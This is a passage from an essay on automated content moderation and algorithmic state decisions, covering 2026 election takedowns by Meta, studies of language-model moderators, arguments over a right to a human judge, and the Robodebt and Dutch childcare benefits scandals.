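These arguments are strongest for images of child abuse that someone has already identified. The software compares a new upload's digital fingerprint with those of known images. A person has already made the difficult judgement about each image on the list, so the software only has to detect copies. Such images have almost no lawful use on a social network. This kind of matching comes closest to passing the European Court's test.

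Software that tries to recognise new abuse images has to interpret them. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures for a doctor. Google's system flagged the photos, which alone could not show their medical purpose. The company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

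### Judging error rates or single posts

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks critics pay too much attention to cases like this one. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she objects to the usual picture of moderation as a series of small trials, each applying a rule to a post. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large platform makes too many decisions to get every one right.
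2. Earlier choices about thresholds, software and staffing largely determine how many mistakes it makes and of what kind.
3. Reviewing single posts afterwards corrects few of the mistakes and reveals little about those choices.
4. So regulators should examine the choices and the error rates that result from them.

YouTube's experience in 2020 illustrates her second step. When the pandemic sent its reviewers home, the company could either remove less or rely more on software. It chose software, knowing that more lawful videos would be removed. Removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Users appealed against roughly 320,000 of these, and YouTube reversed about half, compared with 25% before. Most of the extra mistakes followed from the company's single decision to risk removing lawful videos rather than leave harmful ones up, not from separate misjudgements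 about each video.

The same figures support her third step. Fewer than 3% of the removals were appealed. If everyone with a good case had appealed, only about 1.4% of all removals would have been wrong, but if the appealed removals were typical, half would have been wrong. YouTube could find out which estimate was closer by checking a random sample of removals, but not from appeals alone.

The objection to Douek is that each speaker has a claim to a correct decision in her own case. A platform that removes someone's lawful post can't answer her complaint by citing its overall accuracy, just as a shop can't answer a person falsely accused of shoplifting by saying its detectives are right 99% of the time. Averages also ignore timing. No Kings' account was suspended for only 90 minutes and was visible for more than 99.98% of the year, but the suspension came in the middle of the coalition's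 day of action.

Douek can reply that human courts make mistakes too, and that a right to individual review mostly helps people who know how to use it. She is right that no one can promise a correct decision on every post. But speakers can still ask a platform to correct a mistake they have pointed out, and an acceptable overall error rate is no reason to refuse. The systems view is more useful for designing and inspecting moderation than for answering a person whom moderation has wronged.

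York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (2020), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, combines the two views. It calls for transparency, which lets outsiders judge the system, and for easy appeals, which serve the individual. Six years later, its demand that automation be temporary looks the least likely to be met, since Meta is making automation permanent.

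### What Europe's public records reveal

To provide data for inspecting moderation systems, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. Each statement records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. The Act also requires human involvement in complaints.

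Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million of these statements from two months of 2023, covering the largest social media platforms. Platforms had used automation to detect and decide most cases, but X said it used none. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. Many entries were inconsistent, especially X's. Platforms have since shifted more work to language models, so the automated share is probably higher now, but the total depends on how honestly and uniformly companies fill in the form.

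The database also cannot show how many decisions were wrong. A spam filter that blocks a million fake advertisements and a classifier that removes a thousand political jokes both appear as automated decisions, so any percentage will mostly reflect the spam filter. In a later study, Shahi and colleagues examined 1.58 billion decisions over eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election and found no significant change in how the eight platforms enforced their rules. The platforms may already have had suitable rules for elections, or they may have taken no special care.

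### Slurs, quotations and jokes

Older filters looked for forbidden words and patterns, so they often removed posts that used a slur affectionately or quoted a threat to condemn it. Language models can process a whole conversation along with a written policy, which should help them recognize such uses. In tests, the improvement depends on the model and the instructions its designers give it.

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Some sentences were positive apart from a slur. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a specialised moderation model from the French company Mistral treated slurs as harmful almost regardless of context, whereas other systems gave weight to the speaker's apparent intent. One platform could therefore keep a sentence that another would remove, because they used different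 software. The sentences came from templates and lacked the thread or profile that a reader would normally see, so the test may exaggerate mistakes on real posts.

An earlier test by Dorn and colleagues (2024) did supply information about the speaker. They built examples in which LGBTQ people used slurs about themselves without malice, and asked gender-queer annotators to judge whether each was harmful. All five models did worst on texts with signs that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, where none scored above 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If such models enforced a policy meant to protect a minority, the policy would most affect members of that minority.

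People often repeat harmful speech in order to condemn it. Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found that language models confused using harmful words with mentioning them, and so flagged posts that rebutted hatred or misinformation. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors, which suggests that part of the problem is how platforms set up their systems, not what the models can understand. Developers have replaced most of the models in all three studies, so the scores don't describe current systems, but a platform has no grounds to assume the problem is gone if it hasn't repeated such tests on its newer software.

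Satire is also hard to judge, because a good parody looks like the thing it mocks. Even a system that considers context needs the right words to work from. During Brazil's campaign, according to complaints that Wallace describes, Meta's automatic translation changed a comment calling Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" to "future president". A human or automated moderator relying on that translation would have read an insult as praise.

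### The removals of October 2026

Meta has blamed software for most of its disputed restrictions during the autumn elections of 2026. The evidence for that explanation is good in some cases and weak in others.

When Instagram suspended the No Kings account, Meta's spokesman first said that the account had posted, shared or commented too often. The coalition answered that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day the spokesman said instead that a tool using Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like a bot. He said this "caused our automated protections to incorrectly take the No Kings Instagram account offline" (Torff, 2026, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*). Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*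 (2026) adds that an automated review found the mistake about an hour later, though the organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m., four hours after the suspension.

Meta gave automation as the cause in both explanations, and no published evidence contradicts this. But the claim relies on the word of Meta, which changed its story overnight and would rather admit a technical fault than a political choice. Meta did not answer when Legum asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted the company about No Kings.

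If the second explanation is true, a security system reacted to traffic without judging what No Kings said, so even perfect detection of satire would have made no difference. The system needed information about whose account it was and what day it was. In a statement on 20 October, the Oversight Board (2026) asked why Meta had not put No Kings in its cross-check programme, which can guarantee human review before Meta acts against an important civic group. The Board also warned that wrongful removals before an election can have an "irreversible chill" on political participation.

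Some of the Brazilian complaints concern advertising by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign. The Oversight Board says Meta applied its fraud rules too strictly to his ad accounts. ABC News reports that Meta employees acknowledged in leaked messages that the campaign's ability to boost posts was limited, and that engineers attributed the limits to system failures and automated errors. Automation is therefore the likely cause. The messages are better evidence than a press statement because the employees were not writing for the public, but nobody outside the company has examined the systems.

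Meta's image generator was certainly acting automatically when it refused to make pictures of Lula but made pictures of Bolsonaro. Meta blamed a loophole. Dias (2026), in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election*, notes that the tool did draw Lula for users outside Brazil, which suggests that a person had configured it to block those pictures within the country.

The cause of Revelando Brasil's removal is unknown. Meta said only that it had restored the profile after an internal review. The cause is also unknown for most of the 1,100 or more complaints about blocked accounts and lost reach that CTRL+Z, a campaign group Dias co-founded, collected from users. More than 90% came from Lula's supporters, but a survey by a group campaigning against Meta would attract them even if Bolsonaro's supporters had been affected as much. Bolsonaro's campaign also said that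 Meta had treated it unfairly.

Better evidence of automatic removal comes from Meta itself. CTRL+Z's *#MetaAssumeEsseBO* (2026), citing federal prosecutors, reports that the company admitted automatically blocking 206,910 items between 1 and 5 October, around the first round of voting. The prosecutors found that many of these blocks had no individual justification and that some carried labels such as terrorism or child sexual exploitation. The figure does not show how many blocks were mistakes or which candidate they hurt.

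Proof that software made the mistakes would not settle the charge of bias either, since software can treat two sides differently without anyone intending it. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's claim of technical faults. By early November, after Lula had won the runoff, the electoral court had not decided whether to fine the company.

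On 21 October federal prosecutors sued Meta and separately sent it a formal recommendation (Oliveira, 2026, *Ministério Público encurrala Meta para barrar bloqueios e restrições nas eleições*). They allege more than a thousand cases of disproportionate moderation and seek fines of 500,000 reais per account if Meta disobeys (Nery, 2026, *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*). According to CTRL+Z, they also asked the court to forbid blocks decided by an algorithm alone.

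Such a ban would be affordable, since some 430 people working eight-hour shifts could check the roughly 41,000 admitted blocks a day at five minutes each. But if reviewers had to check every block before it took effect, known abuse images would stay up while they waited for review. The recommendation is narrower and asks only for human review of posts about demonstrations and protests. *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) describes a still narrower measure, the two-hour review that Meta promised the court. That review covered only the campaigns' advertising accounts, so it would not have helped Revelando Brasil, and it could have taken longer than No Kings was offline.

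## The claim to be judged by another human

Brazil's prosecutors wanted people to check Meta's blocks because they thought the software had made many mistakes. That reason gets weaker as software improves, so a lasting one would have to hold even when the software is right. Suppose a court's software sentences a burglar to three years in prison, and several experienced judges later read the file and agree with the sentence. The burglar still objects that no human decided his case.

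A correct decision can still wrong someone. A judge who convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin, or without letting him speak, would treat him badly even though the verdict was right. But these are faults of procedure, and a machine can follow a better procedure. Someone who claims a right to be judged by another human needs a reason why the decider has to be human.

### Judges who could be judged

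Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason that better technology will not undermine. They find it in democratic equality, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, people rule themselves as equals.
2. When one person judges another, they remain equals only if their roles could be reversed, so that the judge might one day face the same kind of judgement.
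3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
4. So a machine that judges people violates democratic equality, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the term role-reversibility for the condition that whoever judges could also be judged. Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors return to ordinary life after the verdict, and any of them could later become a defendant. A juror who knows this may look at the accused and think "there but for the grace of God go I". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

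Human courts often fail this condition too. An immigration judge who is a citizen can order a foreigner's deportation but will never face deportation herself. But a Meta reviewer with an Instagram account could lose it under the rules she applies. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask only for a "meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed, and the immigration judge may meet that looser condition. It is also easier for an automated system to meet, since sentencing software could one day sentence the legislators who adopted it and the engineers who built it.

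Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves further ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end might be to stop judges from becoming a privileged class that hands out punishments it will never suffer. Human judges must be subject to the law to prevent this, but software has no privileges to protect. The people who control the software may have some, but they can stand trial like anyone else.

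Ebrahimi Afrouzi does oppose AI judges, but on a different ground. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he argues that their outputs do not rest on the rationales a valid judgment needs.

### Mercy

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026), a notice of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, says that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is undeserved and cannot be fully explained by legal rules. The notice concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

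A dilemma supports the stronger claim. If a program shortens the sentence of every offender who is the only carer of a small child, those offenders are entitled to the reduction, so it is not mercy. If the program shortens sentences at random, that is not mercy either. However, a language model fits neither description neatly, because it can read a long account of someone's life and recommend leniency without applying any rule that a person wrote down. Whether that counts as mercy depends on whether mercy requires fellow feeling from someone who could suffer the same punishment. If it does, a machine that cannot suffer cannot show mercy. If mercy requires only the power to relent, a state could delegate that power to a machine, as it delegates other powers.

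Huq (2020) objects in *A Right to a Human Decision* that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human judge. This does not follow. Everyone who buys a raffle ticket is entitled to a place in the draw, although nobody is entitled to win. Similarly, the burglar might have no right to leniency but still have a right to a judge who could grant it.

Even so, the argument from mercy covers only some decisions. It suits criminal cases, where the state gives up a punishment it could have imposed. In a dispute between two parties, mercy to one comes at the other's expense, as when judges in Posner and Saran's experiment avoided applying a cap on damages for a badly injured woman. The argument doesn't apply to age checks, where people need only a correct estimate of their age.

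### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the burglar a more personal complaint. She is concerned with grave decisions by people who already have duties to the person concerned, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. Her main argument is this:

1. People in such roles owe those they decide about recognition respect, which is Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a moral agent.
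2. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight, by endorsing the decision as her own and facing what it will do to that life.
3. An AI system cannot bear this weight, and an official who merely passes on its output does not.
4. So leaving such decisions to AI denies people the respect that others owe them, even if experts would have decided the same way.

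Susienka thinks that when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, somebody should have to face what that means. She assumes that the decision may not be a mistake, so her point is not that there is nobody to blame for one.

Susienka also thinks that delegation degrades the people who used to decide. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the man in front of her may begin to doubt that the law is just, but she is less likely to question it if software imposes the sentence. Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies break down when people stop feeling responsible for their society. She fears that citizens who hand over grave decisions will lose both this sense of responsibility and the ability to act on it.

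The second premise is the hardest to establish. Armies send an officer to tell parents that their son has died, because a text message would be an insult even though the news would be the same. This supports Susienka's view that people owe one another more than accurate information at such moments. But the officer did not decide that the soldier should die, and a court could likewise send someone to explain a machine's sentence to the burglar, answer his questions and listen to his anger. Susienka would say that this person reports the decision without taking responsibility for it. The burglar may agree, but he then has to explain why it matters to him that somebody found his sentence hard to impose.

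Many human decisions fail Susienka's test as well. An official who decides 80 claims in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each and is unlikely to think about what every refusal will do to a family. Susienka can accept this, because she says that respect is also missing when responsibility is so diffuse that nobody feels it. But then a human decider is not enough, and people also have a claim to the decider's attention. An agency that replaces these officials with a good machine takes little recognition away from its claimants. It does give up the chance to provide more by allowing the officials more time. How much that chance is worth depends on whether the agency would ever have paid for the extra time.

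van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, also values a judge's attention. Following the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, she argues that judges have to learn to see the particular person before them, and that anyone with a "fixed picture" of another person is already misperceiving them. She fears that AI in the courts will disrupt this learning. Yet she also describes how badly people can do it. For example, they have long misread autistic people's expressions as meaningless, and they often fail to see Black, disabled and trans people as having full inner lives. For a defendant whom judges habitually misread, a machine that never looks at his face could be an improvement.

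Huq makes a related point about dignity. People who go before an official may have to listen while a powerful stranger, who may simply dislike them, discusses their failings. He notes that users of a therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants, who already face stigma, might also find a machine less humiliating. Susienka concedes that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and would not stop them from having one.

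### The right to be an exception

The burglar might also say that the software gave him a sentence that suits people like him, without anyone checking how like them he was. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, turn this kind of complaint into a right:

1. A rule drawn from data works well on average, so it will be unsuitable for some people through no fault of their own.
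2. Nobody knows in advance who all these people are, since otherwise the designers could correct the rule.
3. So a rule's overall accuracy does not show that it suits a particular person.
4. Before harming someone on the basis of such a rule, a decider should therefore take care to exclude the possibility that he is an exception, and the greater the harm, the more care is due.

Exceptions can arise because people like the burglar are rare in the training data, or because the data comes from somewhere with different conditions, as it did for the benefit claimant whose only bus never came. The model may also be too simple or lack a relevant fact.

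American law already requires courts to allow for exceptions when the punishment is grave enough. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing death. In 2012 it rejected mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles on similar grounds.

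Cen and Raghavan ask decision-makers to consider how much a rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm the decision could do. More facts about a person can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because some of it concerns events that have not happened yet. A college that predicts an applicant's grades cannot know which friends she will make or whether she will need a job. Cen and Raghavan also imagine a court that must decide at a child's birth whether to lock him up for life to prevent a murder. Even if the court knew everything knowable about the newborn, it would not know enough to justify that harm.

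How sure a court should be before it jails a defendant depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If jailing a harmless defendant is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, a court that wants to do the least harm should jail anyone who is more than 50% likely to be dangerous. If jailing a harmless defendant is nine times as bad, the court should jail only those who are more than 90% likely to be dangerous.

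A correct decision can violate this right. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend wrongs her passengers even if nothing is coming the other way. Similarly, a court that jails a man without asking whether a prediction fits him treats him recklessly, even if he would have absconded. To show that he was wronged, he does not have to prove that the court made a mistake, which the selective labels problem would make impossible.

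This is a good account of how a correct decision can wrong someone, but it doesn't show that the decider must be human. Software can decline to decide when its result is too uncertain, and Cen and Raghavan do not oppose data-driven rules as such. They do think people have one advantage, because a judge can consider a fact that nobody expected, while most data-driven rules accept only a fixed list of inputs. A scoring formula has this limit, but a language model can read a claimant's letter about the missing bus, although it may still give the fact the wrong weight.

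### Huq's four grounds

Huq asks whether any general principle could support a right to a human decision when a state grants benefits or coerces people. Because people design every system, he takes the right to mean that a person must be involved after the machine has classified someone. He considers four possible grounds for it:

1. Accuracy: human decisions might contain fewer mistakes.
2. The interests of the decision subject, who may want to take part and give her reasons.
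3. The quality of the state's decision, which should rest on reasons and treat her as an individual.
4. Wider effects on power, on officials' habits and on the development of the law.

He quickly dismisses accuracy as a reason to prefer human judges, since he thinks machines often make fewer mistakes in tasks that both can do. He adds that if a machine's errors fall unequally on different groups, returning to people who make more errors does not solve the problem.

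The interest in giving reasons has more appeal. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq points out that people the machine had correctly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, could also use a right to human review. Officials cannot reliably tell the two groups apart, and the people who appeal may be those with more money or knowledge rather than those with better cases.

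Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making federal sentencing guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. So Huq would rather improve the system for everybody than correct cases one at a time. In his view, Taylor should ask whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. Like Douek's defence of error rates, his argument does not explain why an agency may ignore a mistake that someone has pointed out.

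Huq responds to the demand for reasons by arguing that states often act without giving any, and that a machine's designers have already built reasons into it. He also does not think it wrong in itself to rely on generalisations, as states do when they require seat belts. He sees a difference when a state must decide whether someone did something in the past, because punishing people for what their group tends to do would give nobody an incentive to behave. But he thinks this interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not to the person it punishes.

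Huq accepts that human involvement can have wider effects, such as slowing the state down and keeping the law open to change. But he thinks an individual right achieves this only haphazardly, because it depends on who happens to use it. He expects audits to protect more reliably against excessive trust in machines, and would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

He therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. He thinks the right should also incorporate due process, privacy and equality. The burglar could then demand evidence that the software works properly, but could not insist on a human judge.

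This is a strong case against a right covering every decision, but a weaker one against Susienka's claim about grave decisions. Huq himself thinks machines should not make morally charged judgements, and choosing a punishment often requires one. The burglar might therefore get a human judge anyway, but only because machines are bad at the task. In 2020 Huq saw no reason to expect them to improve in the foreseeable future. If they did, only Susienka's objection would remain.

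### What people think is fair

Huq suggests that the demand for human review may be little more than an "aesthetic preference". Experiments help to explain this demand. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked ordinary people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings led by human or AI judges. Participants rated human judges as fairer, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. The gap narrowed when the AI-led proceeding included a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret, and in some comparisons people rated an AI-led proceeding as no less fair than a human-led one. The preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the parties could speak or the judge understood them.

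In two experiments with 1,822 participants, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and that trust in algorithmic judges was especially low when a case was emotionally complex. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach (2023) gave people descriptions of decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee relocation. People rated fully automated decisions as the least fair. They gave the highest ratings to decisions by a person who used a machine's prediction and kept a high degree of control, above those by a person deciding alone.

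Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's results may weaken the burglar's claim. If people favour human judges mainly because they expect them to be more accurate, most of them may not think that a correct machine decision wrongs anyone. Evidence that the machine was more accurate might lead them to prefer it. But the participants rated imaginary cases, and someone facing prison may care more about who decides.

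Ratings cannot settle the moral question. A hearing might raise them even if the software ignored everything the parties said, and people can dislike a system that serves them well. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look found defective pipes far less often. Perceived fairness still has practical value, since some research links being heard by an official to obeying the law afterwards, although later work has challenged that evidence. But this gives an institution a reason to seem fair, not necessarily to be fair.

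### What human decisions would cost

Flint found fewer defective pipes when it relied on human judgement. If a machine would get 4% of 10,000 cases wrong and people would get 6% wrong, human decisions would produce 600 mistakes instead of 400, or one extra mistake for every 50 people judged.

The 200 extra errors are a net figure. If machine and human errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 24 of the 10,000 cases. Choosing human deciders then prevents errors for 376 people and causes them for 576 others. Nobody can tell beforehand who these people will be, so everyone faces the same choice between a 4% risk of error from the machine and a 6% risk from a human.

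If the only danger were too long a sentence, the burglar could reasonably accept the higher risk. American defendants may already refuse a lawyer and represent themselves, even if that makes them more likely to lose. But if a judge wrongly releases a violent man, his next victim never agreed to the extra risk. Offering everyone a choice also helps the guilty. If people miss 10% of frauds and the machine misses 5%, every fraudster has a reason to ask for a person. The choice is therefore easiest to leave to individuals when mistakes in their favour do little harm to anyone else, as in a dispute over a small late fee.

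For sentencing, the choice belongs to the public, acting through a legislature. Voters already accept that courts free some guilty people to protect innocent ones, and they could also decide that having people take responsibility for punishing one another is worth 200 extra errors in 10,000 cases. Susienka likewise wants public deliberation to settle which decisions people must make. But if those errors fall mainly on a minority whom judges misread, the majority would gain recognition by letting that minority bear the harm. A legislature could reduce this unfairness by letting defendants give up the human judge, provided that the machine does not make more mistakes that harm other people.

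The number of extra errors people make will also change. If the machine's error rate fell to 1% while people's stayed at 6%, human decisions would lead to 500 extra errors. The burglar's complaint would be just as strong, but many people who would accept 200 extra errors to meet it might refuse to accept 500. They can consistently say that a correct machine decision wrongs him and that sparing other people so many mistakes matters more. Susienka allows for this, since she accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option despite what people lose by using it.

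## Who answers for the decision, and with what reasons

Even a machine that gets only 1% of 10,000 cases wrong makes 100 mistakes, and the people who suffer them will want someone to answer for it. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops a claimant's payments and she falls behind with her rent. She might want four different things:

1. Reasons: an explanation of why the agency stopped her payments.
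2. Blame: an admission from whoever was at fault.
3. Compensation: money for the harm.
4. Loss of office: the dismissal or resignation of someone responsible.

People use "accountability" to mean compensation, punishment, blame and giving reasons, and automation affects each differently. Compensation is the easiest to preserve, because a government agency would normally pay for a caseworker's mistake too, and the law can make it pay without finding anyone at fault. The manager who bought the software and the minister who approved it can still be punished by losing their jobs, though dismissing the software would punish nobody. Blame is harder to place if everyone was careful and the software made a mistake that nobody expected. Reasons are most at risk, because there may be nobody at the agency who knows why the software chose a particular person.

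### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because a machine chose the act. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows that learning machines create such gaps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
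2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent.
3. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of what it does.
4. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So some harms will have nobody to answer for them, unless society finds a new way to assign responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but it could not have known what the lift would do that day. Matthias contrasts this with conventional code written line by line, where he thinks every error is the programmer's.

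Unlike the lift, a language model usually stops learning before its developers release it. The second premise still largely applies, since nobody can work out from a model's billions of internal numbers how it will treat an unfamiliar case.

### The institution that chose the system

The obvious reply is that the institution that chose to use the machine should answer for the results. The imaginary platform that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest accounts can't tell which users it will ban by mistake, but it knows there will be about 5,000. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that any particular decision will be right. But a company that knows one in a thousand of its kettles will explode is to blame for the explosions, even though it can't tell which kettles are faulty. The first premise is therefore too strict. An institution that controls how often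 its system makes mistakes, and what happens to the people affected, has enough control to answer for those mistakes.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci goes further and argues that delegating a decision never reduces the delegator's responsibility for the outcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) illustrates this with hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget among treatments. If the result is bad, Di Nucci would hold them as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher disagrees, because a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting decision is blameworthy, as when two people pick a respected arbitrator who then rules badly.

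Danaher is right about blame. An agency that tested its software thoroughly may not deserve blame for a rare kind of mistake that nobody could have foreseen. But it can still explain what happened, pay for the harm and correct the decision. Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, argues that if nobody is a fitting target for blame, nothing is missing. That is true of a lightning strike, but an agency that stops someone's benefits has acted against them in its own name, so it owes them a response even if nobody is to blame. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that these disputes largely repeat older ones about how far responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment.

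Responsibility is also harder to assign in practice when several organisations share the work. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how those who design, buy, run and oversee a system for automated welfare or immigration decisions can each point to the others, leaving no one responsible. The law can prevent this by making the institution that deploys the system answer to the person affected and leaving it to recover its costs from the vendor.

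### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher thinks that society should welcome some responsibility gaps when the choice is tragic, meaning that obligations conflict so badly that every option involves a wrong. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, doctors sometimes had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. A doctor who makes such a choice may feel guilty whatever she does, and other people may blame her unfairly. If a machine chooses, nobody has to bear that guilt or blame. Susienka would see this as a loss, since she thinks somebody ought to feel the weight of a grave decision.

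Danaher limits his proposal to reliable systems and choices that really are tragic, and he wants open deliberation before anyone delegates such choices. He also suggests public insurance funds to compensate victims of unexpected harm without blaming any individual or holding them liable.

Most of the decisions discussed so far are not tragic. Camille Hanson either was or was not defrauding people, and Meta would have wronged nobody by leaving an honest user alone. Institutions may still be tempted to describe ordinary carelessness as a hard choice. Danaher discusses this danger as "agency laundering", or using a machine to obscure one's own part in an outcome. His example, from Alan Rubel and colleagues, is Facebook's reluctance to accept responsibility after its automated tools helped advertisers reach anti-Semitic audiences.

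Even with ventilators, somebody has to decide how a machine should weigh a 50-year-old's life against an 80-year-old's. That burden moves from the doctor at the bedside to the committee that sets the weights. This may be a good reason to automate, because a committee can share the burden and debate the choice in public. But its members then answer for the policy, so there is no gap in responsibility.

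### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave her income for the year. The software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half therefore seemed to have earned A$1,000 in fortnights when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. The government demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old.

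In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

A clerk with a calculator could have applied Robodebt's central rule, and the scheme did not involve a learned model. By Matthias's account there was no responsibility gap, because people wrote the rule and could have predicted what it would do. People also decided to treat an average as proof of a debt, to make recipients disprove it, and to remove the staff who had checked each case. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Automation mainly increased the number of cases, from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

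The government eventually repaid the victims, agreed to a A$112 million settlement in 2020, and agreed in 2025 to pay them a further A$475 million in compensation. A full account of the reasons took much longer than it should have because it depended on the royal commission's power to demand documents and question ministers. The commission criticised Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, but he rejected its findings. No minister resigned over the scheme. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left.

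### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded ruinous repayments from them for small mistakes. The scandal had three distinct parts, although people often cite it as an example of harm by algorithm.

The harshest part was officials' interpretation of the law, which required parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs to repay the whole benefit. A mother who had received €9,000 and could not account for €100 of her own share might owe €9,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

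The second part was a learned model, which the authority introduced in 2013 to score applications for risk. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, describes how the model used applicants' nationality as a risk factor. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but it did not decide that anyone had committed fraud.

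The third part was human suspicion. In 2014, for example, officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. Years later, some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

The scandal is therefore weak evidence about how much harm learned models do by themselves. The harm began before 2013, and the strict rule would have ruined families no matter how officials selected them. But it does show how a biased model can send more members of one group into a system that treats everyone harshly.

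Dutch politicians faced greater consequences than those in Australia, at least briefly. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, but Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and then formed the next government. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, and prosecutors decided not to bring charges.

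### Why people need reasons

Many victims in both countries could not challenge a decision because they didn't understand how officials had reached it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions owe people explanations for this kind of reason:

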